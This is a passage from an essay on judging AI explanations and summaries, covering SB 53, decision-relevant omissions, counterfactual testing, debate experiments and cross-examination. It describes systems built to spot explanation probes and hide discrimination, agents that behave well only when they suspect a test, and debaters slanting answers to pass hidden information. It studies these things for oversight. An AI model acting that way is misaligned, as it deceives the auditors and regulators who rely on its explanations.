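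The Court left open when a statement becomes a half-truth. One answer, based on decision-relevance, is that it becomes one when the missing qualification would change the choice a competent reader makes by relying on the statement. A court might want a looser test, for the reasons the Court gave in *TSC*. These rules protect people who trade securities, so a hospital misled by a model card would need a different law.

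### California's SB 53

California has such a law for the gravest risks. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the state's emergency services office (Cal OES, 2025). It forbids developers of the most capable AI models to make any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The travel company could not use the law against its vendor, because "catastrophic" covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

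The ban also applies to what large developers say about following their own safety frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law firm notes that developers can use a system card to make the disclosures SB 53 requires. A sentence that simplifies something for customers in such a card can therefore also expose the company to a state fine.

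The law exempts statements that were "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Late amendments added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, as PolicyRisk notes.

The exception requires a statement to have been reasonable as well as made in good faith. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave no useful help with biological weapons in testing, and later discovers that a fault in the test software had cut the model's answers short. If the developer had checked the software with reasonable care, the exception would presumably protect it. But the report would still have misled an official who relied on it, so a developer's immunity is not evidence that its summary was adequate.

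SB 53's ban also does not specify a reader, whereas *TSC* specified a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. A regulator, a hospital and a member of the public may read the same statement about catastrophic risk and face different choices. A court deciding whether the statement was materially misleading would probably have to choose among these readers first.

The law remains in force in December 2026, and California is still working out how to implement it. Ziosi and colleagues examine that process in *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring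 (Office of the Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

### Readers with different decisions

Courts can assume a standard investor, but the readers of an AI summary vary widely. Martens and colleagues argue that whether an explanation is good depends on the reader's goal and circumstances, and that the detail a developer needs may overwhelm a user. A critic could conclude that making summaries relevant to readers' decisions requires a separate summary for every reader, which nobody has time to write.

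It often requires much less than that. The four companies in the table have the same mix of short and long tasks and differ only in what a failure costs them.

| Cost of a failure | Agent pays below | Best choice given "2%" | Best choice given both rates | Regret per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 20% | Use for everything | Use for everything | €0 |
| €200 | 5% | Use for everything | Use for short tasks | €1.20 |
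| €800 | 1.25% | Do not use | Use for short tasks | €1.80 |
| €2,000 | 0.5% | Do not use | Do not use | €0 |

The 2% figure is sufficient for the companies in the top and bottom rows. It makes one of the two middle companies too cautious and the other not cautious enough, and the overly cautious one loses more. Replacing the single figure with two rates, 1% for short tasks and 11% for long ones, removes the regret in every row. The two rates would also help companies with a different mix of tasks. For example, a buyer that loses €200 per failure and can't separate its tasks should use the agent as long as fewer than 40% of them are long, because at 40% the average failure rate reaches 5%. A vendor can therefore serve many buyers by adding one number to the summary, and should look for such numbers before writing separate versions.

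Some readers do need their own summary. For example, an insurer may want to know the largest loss a single failure could cause, and failure rates don't show that, even if the vendor reports them separately for very narrow types of task.

### Decisions the writer did not foresee

The vendor may never have thought of the insurer. Summaries get passed on, and people use them for decisions the writer could not have anticipated. Even the weekend figures, which the travel company can safely ignore, would matter to a buyer that loses €500 per failure. That buyer's threshold is 2%, so it should use the agent on weekdays but not at weekends.

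A writer can't test a summary against every possible decision, but she can state which decision she wrote it for. The label "This figure is for companies with a similar mix of short and long tasks, deciding whether to use the agent for all of them" would have warned off the firm with only long tasks. She can also keep the test records where readers facing other decisions can find them. This only partly solves the problem, because someone who copies the 2% into a slide will probably leave out the label. A short qualification inside the sentence, such as "It fails 1% of short tasks and 11% of long ones," is harder to lose.

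### Who sets the threshold

The 5% threshold comes from the assumption that a failure costs €200. The company can look up the cost of a booking error, but someone has to judge how bad the harm from a wrong medical dose or a leaked password is. A writer who uses her own threshold to decide which facts to include has made that judgement for the reader.

It is better to state the threshold, because a writer who leaves it out still has to judge what else to omit. Often the writer can turn it into a question that the reader answers for herself. The vendor could write, "Using this product on long tasks pays only if a failure costs you less than about €91." The €91 is the €10 saving divided by the 11% failure rate. The writer needs to know those two figures, but not how bad a failure would be for the reader.

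A harder problem is that the reader's costs may leave out other people's losses. If a failed booking costs the company €200 and its stranded customer another €500, counting both lowers the threshold from 5% to about 1.4%. A summary can therefore be sufficient for the company's decision and still help it harm its customers. Decision-relevance doesn't determine whose losses should count, but stating the €200 figure at least lets a regulator or a customer see that the company counted only its own.

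### The writer's power

Whoever decides which facts are relevant can hide the awkward ones and could still claim to have kept only what was relevant. Martens and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose autonomous vehicle has been in an accident. Its published explanations point to bad road conditions and human error, which may both be real causes, but leave out that the car's brakes responded late. They also describe a bank that tells a rejected woman which changes to her income, job tenure and loan would have got her approved, but deliberately withholds the fact that she would have been approved if she were a man.

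An outsider who learns about the late braking can contest that claim by pointing to a decision the omission could have changed, without having to prove what the manufacturer intended. If a road authority has to decide whether to suspend the manufacturer's cars, the late braking could change its decision, but the weather probably would not.

In *TSC*, the Court gave shareholders the benefit of the doubt about what mattered, partly because managers control what goes into the statement. By the same reasoning, a developer that writes its own summary should keep a fact when it isn't sure whether the fact would change the reader's choice. It can also publish a list of what it dropped and why. If the list says "We left out the weekday and weekend rates because both are below 5%", a buyer with a lower threshold can see that the reason doesn't apply to her. Martens and colleagues go further and support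 legal proposals that would make developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance.

Regret compares a summary with the evidence that exists, so none of this limits the writer's power over what gets measured. If the vendor had never recorded how long its test tasks were, the 2% figure would have been sufficient by this test, even though the agent would still have failed on 11% of the long tasks.

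## Testing the explanation under changed conditions

A writer can calculate regret from evidence she already has, but measuring counterfactual fidelity usually requires new evidence. Someone has to change the system or its inputs and check whether the explanation predicts what happens.

An explanation can fit a model's past behaviour and still be wrong. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that Google's Gemma-3-27B model made when explaining an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, "max", and then adds "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma put the range at 2 to 9. Perhaps Gemma got the arithmetic wrong, or perhaps it assumed that a parameter called "max" must set the upper limit of the result.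 Both explanations fit the mistake, and seeing Gemma repeat it would not show which is correct.

The researchers collected 30 answers to the original prompt, and 26 contained the mistake. They then renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which did not change the calculation, and the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 new answers. If Gemma had simply been bad at this arithmetic, the new names should have made little difference.

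### Predict, run, score

The test has three steps.

1. Turn the explanation into predictions about changed cases. If the names misled Gemma, neutral names should remove the mistake, and other names that suggest a range should bring it back.
2. Run the changed cases on the real system. Change one thing at a time, and repeat each run if the output varies.
3. Count how often the predictions were wrong, and compare this with predictions that someone made without the explanation.

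The explanation of Gemma's mistake held up when tested. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. By contrast, an explanation such as "the model weighs many factors" can't be tested, because nobody can derive a prediction from it. Writing the predictions down before running the tests also helps, since people can stretch a vague explanation to fit almost any result.

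The comparison in the third step matters because many changed cases are easy to predict without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes this comparison in two phases. A predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses how the model will answer the new one. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. If 80% of guesses are right without the explanation and 82% are right with it, the explanation has added two percentage points, and reporting only the 82% would be accurate but would make the explanation seem more useful than it was.

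*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also measures explanations against such a baseline. Across seven domains, models' explanations of their own behaviour overall helped other models predict that behaviour, although some were highly misleading.

### Choosing the questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explaining AI models, gives a general formula for the score:

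*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*q*(*C*), *S*ₑ(*q*))], with *q* drawn from *μ*

- *e* is the explanation, which the paper treats as a surrogate for the system.
- *C* is the system, together with the kind of input on which someone wants to explain its behaviour.
- *q* is a query, meaning a question about what the system does or would do. Its true answer is *q*(*C*), which testers can find by running the system.
- *S*ₑ(*q*) is the answer to the same question that follows from the explanation.
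- *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. In the simplest version it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.
- *μ* is the query distribution, the range of questions the explanation is supposed to answer, with a weight on each.
- E is the average over questions drawn from *μ*.

With the simplest *D*, *L*(*e*) is the share of questions that the explanation gets wrong, so lower is better.

The choice of *μ* can determine the result. Suppose the bank tells Maria, the loan applicant, that she would get the loan if she cut her debt by €2,000. This is correct if her savings stay the same, but wrong if she takes the €2,000 from them.

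*L* is 0 if all the weight is on the question with unchanged savings, and 1 if it is all on the other question. If seven in ten applicants who cut their debts do so from savings, a *μ* that matches their behaviour gives an *L* of 0.7. The choice of *μ* depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to know how the model treats debt can reasonably use the *μ* that gives 0, but Maria needs one that reflects how people pay off loans.

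*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that once someone has fixed *μ*, *D* and the kinds of explanation they will accept, finding the best explanation becomes an objective problem. People with different purposes can then use different explanations without making all explanations equally good. But a writer can still pick a *μ* that favours the explanation she prefers. The paper acknowledges this and calls only for researchers to report their choice. A reader who knows *μ* can at least ask whether it resembles the questions she has to answer.

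### When incompatible explanations score the same

Even if an explanation scores perfectly, other explanations might score just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a tiny system that takes an input of 0 or 1, copies it into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. The output therefore always equals the input.

Someone who thinks that only A affects the output will predict every output correctly. So will someone who thinks that only B does, and someone who thinks that both do. All three explanations have an *L* of 0 as long as *μ* contains only ordinary inputs. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't narrow the choice to one, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple.

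Testers can find out which explanation is right by interfering with the components. If they set the input to 0 but force B to 1, the system outputs 1. If only A mattered, the output would be 0, so the "only A" explanation is wrong. Forcing A to 1 rules out "only B" in the same way, which leaves the explanation that both matter. An engineer who believed "only A" might disable A to stop the system from outputting 1, but the system would behave as before.

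Several incompatible explanations can score equally well on the chosen questions, a problem researchers call non-identifiability. Adding questions to *μ* can eliminate some of the explanations with perfect scores but can never create new ones. Dropping questions has the opposite effect, so a narrow test makes it more likely that a rival explanation would have passed too.

A real network can have many rival explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied small networks trained on toy tasks and found many different circuits, or sets of components, that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits in language models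 from three families by testing every subset of the neurons that a typical analysis would report. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

It is less clear how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that circuits with different structures did the same job and were interchangeable. If that is generally true, someone who only wants to predict the model can use whichever circuit an analyst finds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not. In that case, two careful analysts could submit different circuits as evidence about the same behaviour, and an official who saw only one would not know that the other existed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the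 surviving explanations. For the tiny system, before anyone had interfered with it, an honest summary would have been "Either component is enough to produce the output, and our tests cannot tell which the system uses."

An explanation of a model can also mislead people who read it as an account of the world. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula, trained five kinds of model on them and explained each model with SHAP, a popular method that assigns each input a share of the prediction. All five models were accurate. In the true formula, the share of available credit a borrower was using mattered slightly more than her missed payments, but two of the five explanations reversed the order. If a borrower used such an explanation to decide which problem to fix first, the answer would depend on the type of model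 the lender had trained.

### Three rules for a valid simplification

Sullivan's SIDEs framework offers stricter standards than an average score. Sullivan considers three rules, "map", "elimination" and "prob", for checking that an explanation distorts only what makes no difference. In her notation, *b* is the opaque model and *e* is the explanation.

The map rule requires the same output everywhere:

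*b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*

Rao's proof implies that no explanation simpler than the model can satisfy the rule. Satisfying it would not be enough anyway, because the rule does not cover which features the explanation identifies. As Rudin argued about COMPAS, a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while using different features.

The elimination rule addresses this by checking the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant to a particular decision. It must be possible to remove any set *Y* of them from the inputs *X* without changing that decision:

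*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*)

If an explanation of Maria's refusal treats her postcode and her employer as irrelevant, the bank has to test the model with each one removed and then with both removed. The two might carry the same information about her neighbourhood. If so, removing only one might leave the decision unchanged while removing both changes it, as with A and B in the tiny system.

An explanation that passes the elimination test for Maria may still fail for the next applicant, so someone has to repeat the test for every decision. The test also doesn't check the features that the explanation calls relevant. An explanation that listed every feature as relevant would pass automatically, because it would leave nothing to remove.

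"Remove" is also ambiguous. A bank's model may not accept an application without a postcode, so the bank would have to insert an average value or another applicant's postcode, and the two might give different results. The same problem arises inside language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* compared two common ways of switching off neurons, setting their activity to zero and replacing it with activity from another input, and found that they gave completely different results for the same neurons.

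The prob rule relaxes either of the others by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold *t*:

*P*(rule(*x*)) > *t*

This is more realistic, and Sullivan thinks it could suit engineers looking for common faults or biases in a model. It suits Maria less well, since she wants the actual reason for her refusal, not the most probable one. Sullivan doubts that even a probability of 0.8 is enough to show that an explanation has isolated the difference-makers. She also suggests that a good explanation may have to satisfy both map and elimination, because researchers have built models whose explanations matched the outputs well but hid the feature that mattered.

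A high probability also does not show where the failures are, and they may all be in the same place.

### From 2% to 30%

Suppose an insurer uses a model to handle small claims, and a summary states that the model approves any claim under €500 that comes with a receipt. This is true except when the receipt is a photograph, which the model always rejects. When the insurer tested the summary, almost everyone sent receipts as PDF files, and photographs made up 2% of the cases. The insurer then launched a phone app, and the share of photographs rose to 30%.

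The summary's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on photographed receipts and on other receipts, weighted by the share of each kind.

- In testing: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 2%
- In use: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 30%

The summary used to be wrong about 20 of every 1,000 such claims and is now wrong about 300. Only *μ* has changed, because customers now send different receipts, while the model and the summary are the same as before.

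Li proves a general theorem about such shifts. Start with the test cases, and replace a fraction *λ* of them with cases from a region where the explanation is systematically wrong. Suppose the explanation's average error in that region exceeds the original model's by at least *δ*, and that their average errors in the original tests differed by at most *ε*₀. In the new mix, the explanation's error then exceeds the model's by at least

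*λδ* − *ε*₀

The insurer wants to predict what its model does, so the model counts as error-free here, with *δ* = 1 and *ε*₀ = 0.02. Raising the share of photographs from 2% to 30% requires a *λ* of about 0.286, so the theorem guarantees an error of at least 26.6%. The actual error is 30%. The guarantee is lower because it also has to cover explanations that do slightly better than the model on other cases.

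Every simplification is wrong somewhere, but it can still be reliable where it is used. The theorem shows that a damaging shift is possible, not that one will happen. The ideal gas law fails at high pressure, which does no harm to someone who only uses it for balloons. The insurer ran into trouble because it didn't know about the photographs and had no way to detect when they became common.

Li proposes combining many explanations instead of relying on one, which should help if they fail in different places. But if nobody had tested any photographs, 20 summaries could all have missed the same problem. If 2% of claims are photographs, a random sample of 100 claims has about a 13% chance of containing none.

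A tester can do better by collecting enough cases of each kind and reporting the error for each. "Wrong about every photographed receipt, right about the rest" is still short, and unlike "98% accurate", it remains true when the mix of cases changes. A reader can also use it to calculate the error for her own claims, as a buyer can with separate failure rates for short and long tasks. But this only works for kinds of cases that someone has thought of.

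### Explanations that fit some groups badly

The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared how well explanations matched models for different sexes and races, using four datasets and four explanation methods. They measured fidelity, which in its simplest form is the share of cases in which the explanation gives the same answer as the model, and subtracted the lowest group's fidelity from the average.

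The gaps ranged from almost nothing to very large. In one test, models trained on data from 20,427 law students predicted who would pass the bar exam. LIME's explanations of a neural network had a fidelity for one racial group that was 21.4 percentage points below the average, while for a simpler model the gap was 2 points. For a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care, the gap between the sex with the less faithful explanations and the average was only 0.8 points. All the explanations agreed with their models more than 85% of the time overall, so the largest gaps were hard to detect from the averages.

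A reader also could not have guessed which group fared worst, because it was not always the smallest. Using fewer features could widen the gaps between groups, as it did for explanations of single decisions on the intensive-care data. A writer who shortens an explanation should therefore measure its fidelity again for each group.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that an explanation can hide discrimination when its errors differ between groups. Suppose a model approves loans for 60% of men and 40% of women. An explanation predicts every man's result correctly but wrongly predicts approval for another 15% of women, bringing their predicted approval rate to 55%. The gap between men and women is 20 points in the model but only 5 in the explanation. The missing 15 points equal the difference between the explanation's average errors for the two groups. If half the applicants are women, the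 explanation still agrees with the model 92.5% of the time, but a regulator who relied on it would conclude that the lender was far fairer than it is.

The researchers tried to close the gaps by giving more weight to cases that the explanation got wrong, or by balancing the groups in the training data. This narrowed some gaps, left others in place and made one substantially larger. Balagopalan told MIT's news office that communicating these details to users is as important as improving the explanations (Zewe, 2022, *In bias we trust?*). An admissions officer, for example, would see the explanation's fidelity for each group of applicants as well as the average.

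### A large test of explanations for chatbots

The datasets in that study have a fixed list of columns, such as age and income, and a tester can change one at a time. A chatbot's prompt can be about anything, so it is much harder to know what to change. Karvonen and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, automated the search with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which produced the renamed-parameter experiment.

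CHIVE runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An AI investigator reads them and flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Another AI checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed a comedy when "I'm hooked on" became "I love".

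The researchers used only the measured effects of the edits, without assuming that the investigator's explanations were correct. They turned these effects into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They discarded everything in between because chance alone could produce such differences. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two batches of 30 responses will still differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50.

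They then asked whether interpretability tools helped an AI agent tell true claims from false ones. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always saw the conversation and the proposed edit. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read a model's internal activity:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about that activity
- a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activity in words
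- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into separate features, each with a short label

None of the tools helped. The researchers scored the agent by how often it gave a higher probability to a true claim than to a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the agent scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. The tools didn't help on a second target model either, or when GPT-5.5 replaced Opus. With the natural language autoencoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

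The natural language autoencoder often led the agent to conclude that an edit would have no effect, which made the agent less accurate on true claims and more accurate on false ones. These changes roughly cancelled out. The tool's descriptions often mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. The researchers found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 true claims (0.6%).

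An accurate-sounding description can mislead. In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked the name for its fame and that changing the default would make no difference. The agent had leaned towards the right answer when it had only the conversation to go on.

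Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read the model's activity, because a tool that altered it could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. They caution that methods that intervene might do better. They also selected behaviours with clean, testable causes. The highest achievable score is unknown, since some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

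The same kinds of tool had also helped in earlier auditing games, in which researchers trained a model to hide a quirk and asked an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools helped because such training leaves unusual traces. For example, if a model is hiding a secret word, a tool may detect that word in the model's activity even though it never appears in the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was working out which part mattered.

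The results for models' explanations of themselves are more mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in the cases CHIVE had found. The explanations helped weaker models predict that behaviour, but their specific, confident claims were often wrong and misled stronger models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a more general benefit, and that models had an advantage over other models in explaining themselves. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a model to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour, another model trained on the same data predicted them equally well.

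Anyone who can run the model is better off testing the change directly. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $2. Explanations matter most when nobody can run a clean experiment, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. If an explanation method fails on questions with known answers, there is little reason to trust it in such cases.

### Predicting without knowing the cause

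An explanation can also predict behaviour correctly while being wrong about what produces it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge strings of parentheses. Checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses gave the right answer on every training example, and so did checking that they were also properly nested. The two rules disagree about a string such as ")(", which has one of each in the wrong order. The researchers wanted to look inside a model as it processed familiar strings and predict which rule it would apply to strings like this.

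Attention controls how strongly a model draws on each symbol it has read. In some models, attention distinguished places where the nesting was wrong from places where it was right. Models whose attention did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones.

The researchers then removed these patterns by making the models attend equally to every symbol. Models with one kind of pattern got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if the pattern helped them apply it. Models with another kind got better, because their pattern had been interfering with the nesting rule even though it was just as good a sign of that rule. On familiar strings, removing attention patterns lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a tester who used only familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

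Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on new inputs is valuable whether or not the explanation identifies the real mechanism. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to differences in how well people tolerate pain and painkillers. A doctor could consider hair colour when choosing a dose, although dyeing the patient's hair would not change the dose the patient needs.

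Prediction is therefore enough for some decisions but not others. The attention patterns can help someone choose which of the 270 models to use for checking nested parentheses, but an engineer who relied on them to make a model better at nesting could strengthen the wrong pattern and make it worse. In the formula, the engineer's *μ* includes questions about changes inside the model, and the explanation is wrong about the effects of those changes.

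Even people who only want to predict a model's behaviour can have trouble relying on this link. Li and colleagues found it by comparing hundreds of small models on artificial tasks with known rules, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a leading chatbot to compare. Such a link can also break once people act on it. Hair colour would stop being useful to the doctor if her patients dyed their hair. Similarly, if a developer trained models until they showed the right attention pattern, the models might show the pattern without having learned the rule. A safety team that relies on a warning sign inside a model should therefore check that the sign still works after every round of training, unless the team knows why it works.

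## Putting the explanation under cross-examination

A writer who tests her own explanation may choose easy questions. In cross-examination, someone who is trying to make the explanation fail chooses them instead. The process has five steps.

1. The writer fixes the explanation in writing, including whom it is for and what it covers.
2. She gives an informed critic the evidence behind it, such as the test records, and access to the system if possible.
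3. The critic reads the fixed text and only then chooses questions.
4. Someone records every question and answer, including "we don't know".
5. The writer revises or narrows any claim that failed, and readers get the new version together with the record.

The earlier claim that an AI agent does not evade monitoring was based on tasks of up to an hour. When the critic asks how long the tasks lasted, a developer that has committed to a text must change the sentence to "We saw no attempt to get around monitoring in 500 tasks of up to an hour." Without that commitment, the developer could reply that it had only meant short tasks.

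### Two ways to defeat a claim

The philosopher John Pollock called a reason to give up a belief a defeater, and distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. For example, someone who sees a red-looking wall will conclude that it is red. If she then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

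A log from an internal trial in which the agent switched off a monitor would be a rebutting defeater. Evidence that the agent had noted, during most of the 500 tasks, that it was probably in a test would be an undercutting defeater. This evidence would not show that the agent evades monitoring anywhere, but an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test could have produced the same 500 clean results.

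The developer has to withdraw or narrow a claim that the critic has rebutted. If the critic has only undercut it, the developer can try to defend it with better evidence, such as tests that the agent cannot tell from real work. Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook, since a critic who searches these 500 records only for bad behaviour will find none.

### Six questions for any summary

The best questions usually depend on the system, but six are worth asking about almost any summary.

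1. What result would have led you to the opposite conclusion? If the writer cannot name one, the tests could not have counted against her claim.
2. Which result that you left out worries you most? This is harder to dodge than "Did you leave anything out?", because every summary leaves something out.
3. What else could have produced these results? This looks for undercutting defeaters.
4. Which of the test conditions will be different for me? A filter, a human checker or the language of the prompts could each make the difference.
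5. How many analyses did you run, and how did you choose which to report? If each of 20 analyses has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, at least one will do so 64% of the time.
6. Who checked this, what could they see, and who chose and paid them?

Readers will rarely find the last question answered in the document itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.30 for discussing their limitations, but 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for describing how the evaluators were selected and paid. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could score 2 on review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and justifying that decision.

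### Twenty questions about 200 results

Imagine a summary that leaves out 200 test results, four of which would change the reader's decision. A critic picks 20 of the 200 at random and asks about them. She misses all four only if each of them is among the 180 she did not pick, and the probability of that is

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 ≈ 0.65

So about two times in three she finds nothing, and the summary appears to have survived.

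Another critic knows where such systems tend to fail, and each of her questions has a one-in-five chance of hitting one of the four. If *h* is the chance that a question hits and *n* is the number of questions, the probability that they all miss is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01

The critic who picks questions at random would need 134 of them to do as well. Even with five questions, the expert misses less often (33% of the time) than the random critic does with 40 (41%).

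Expertise does not help critics find results they cannot see. If the developer hands over 150 of the 200 results and all four are among the other 50, both critics will miss them no matter how many questions they ask. Reporting that a summary "withstood 300 questions" is therefore much less useful than stating who asked them and what records they had.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

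The critic also needs access to the system, because an explainer with something to hide can choose what to explain. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering an applicant it has refused. When several explanations fit the same decision, engineers can look at all of them, but a bank has a reason to give the applicant the one that is hardest to contest.

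The party explaining a decision will have many explanations to choose from. Using a German credit dataset and a common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, each describing changes that would have reversed the decision.

A dishonest bank could go further and rig the system. LIME and SHAP feed a model altered copies of a case, and these copies often look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building systems that discriminated by race or sex in real cases but followed a harmless rule when they detected an artificial copy, so the explanations could hide the discrimination.

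Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system to check its explanations would do better to ignore the explanations and test the system directly. Comparing decisions on real applicants of different races would immediately expose the racial bias in Slack's systems, whatever the charts showed. The critic should therefore test the system as well as question its developer.

Honest answers don't fully solve the problem either. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a party who has to be accurate can still choose which truths to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in. In their mathematical model of a debate, a debater can slant its statements so slightly that it doesn't risk losing, and still convey more and more about an unrelated matter as the rounds go on. Letting the critic set the topics and their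 order removes some of this freedom, but the party answering still controls the framing.

### What debate experiments found

All of this assumes that a reader judges an explanation better after watching an informed opponent attack it. The closest evidence comes from research on AI debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human who knows less than either. They hoped that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

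*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a large piece of software to illustrate why cross-examination might work. A reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step and cites the documentation of a library it uses. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of that library. The judge then only has to look up a version number, without having to understand the software.

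In Irving and colleagues' own, much simpler experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate using questions about science-fiction stories. Judges who could not read the story chose between two answers. Two AI models that had read it each defended one answer, and a tool confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

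| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

Part of this gain must have come from the quotations, which gave judges information they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested AI judges on nine tasks, in most of which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On every task, the judges did better with a debate than with one adviser. But they clearly did better with a debate than on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judges did not. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, it convinced the judges equally often whether it was right or wrong. Someone who reads a developer's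 summary without hearing from a critic is in much the same position as the judges who heard from only one adviser.

Experiments with newer models help explain the mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the arithmetic of the 200 results, in which a few good questions did better than many poor ones.

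Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people who already had opinions, as officials and executives usually do. The participants chose between two statements on unfamiliar technical topics, and about half began with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. This is good evidence that an opponent helps, but random guessing would have scored about 50%, so a decision-maker who has watched a debate should still want to check the crucial fact herself.

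### A flaw that nobody can find

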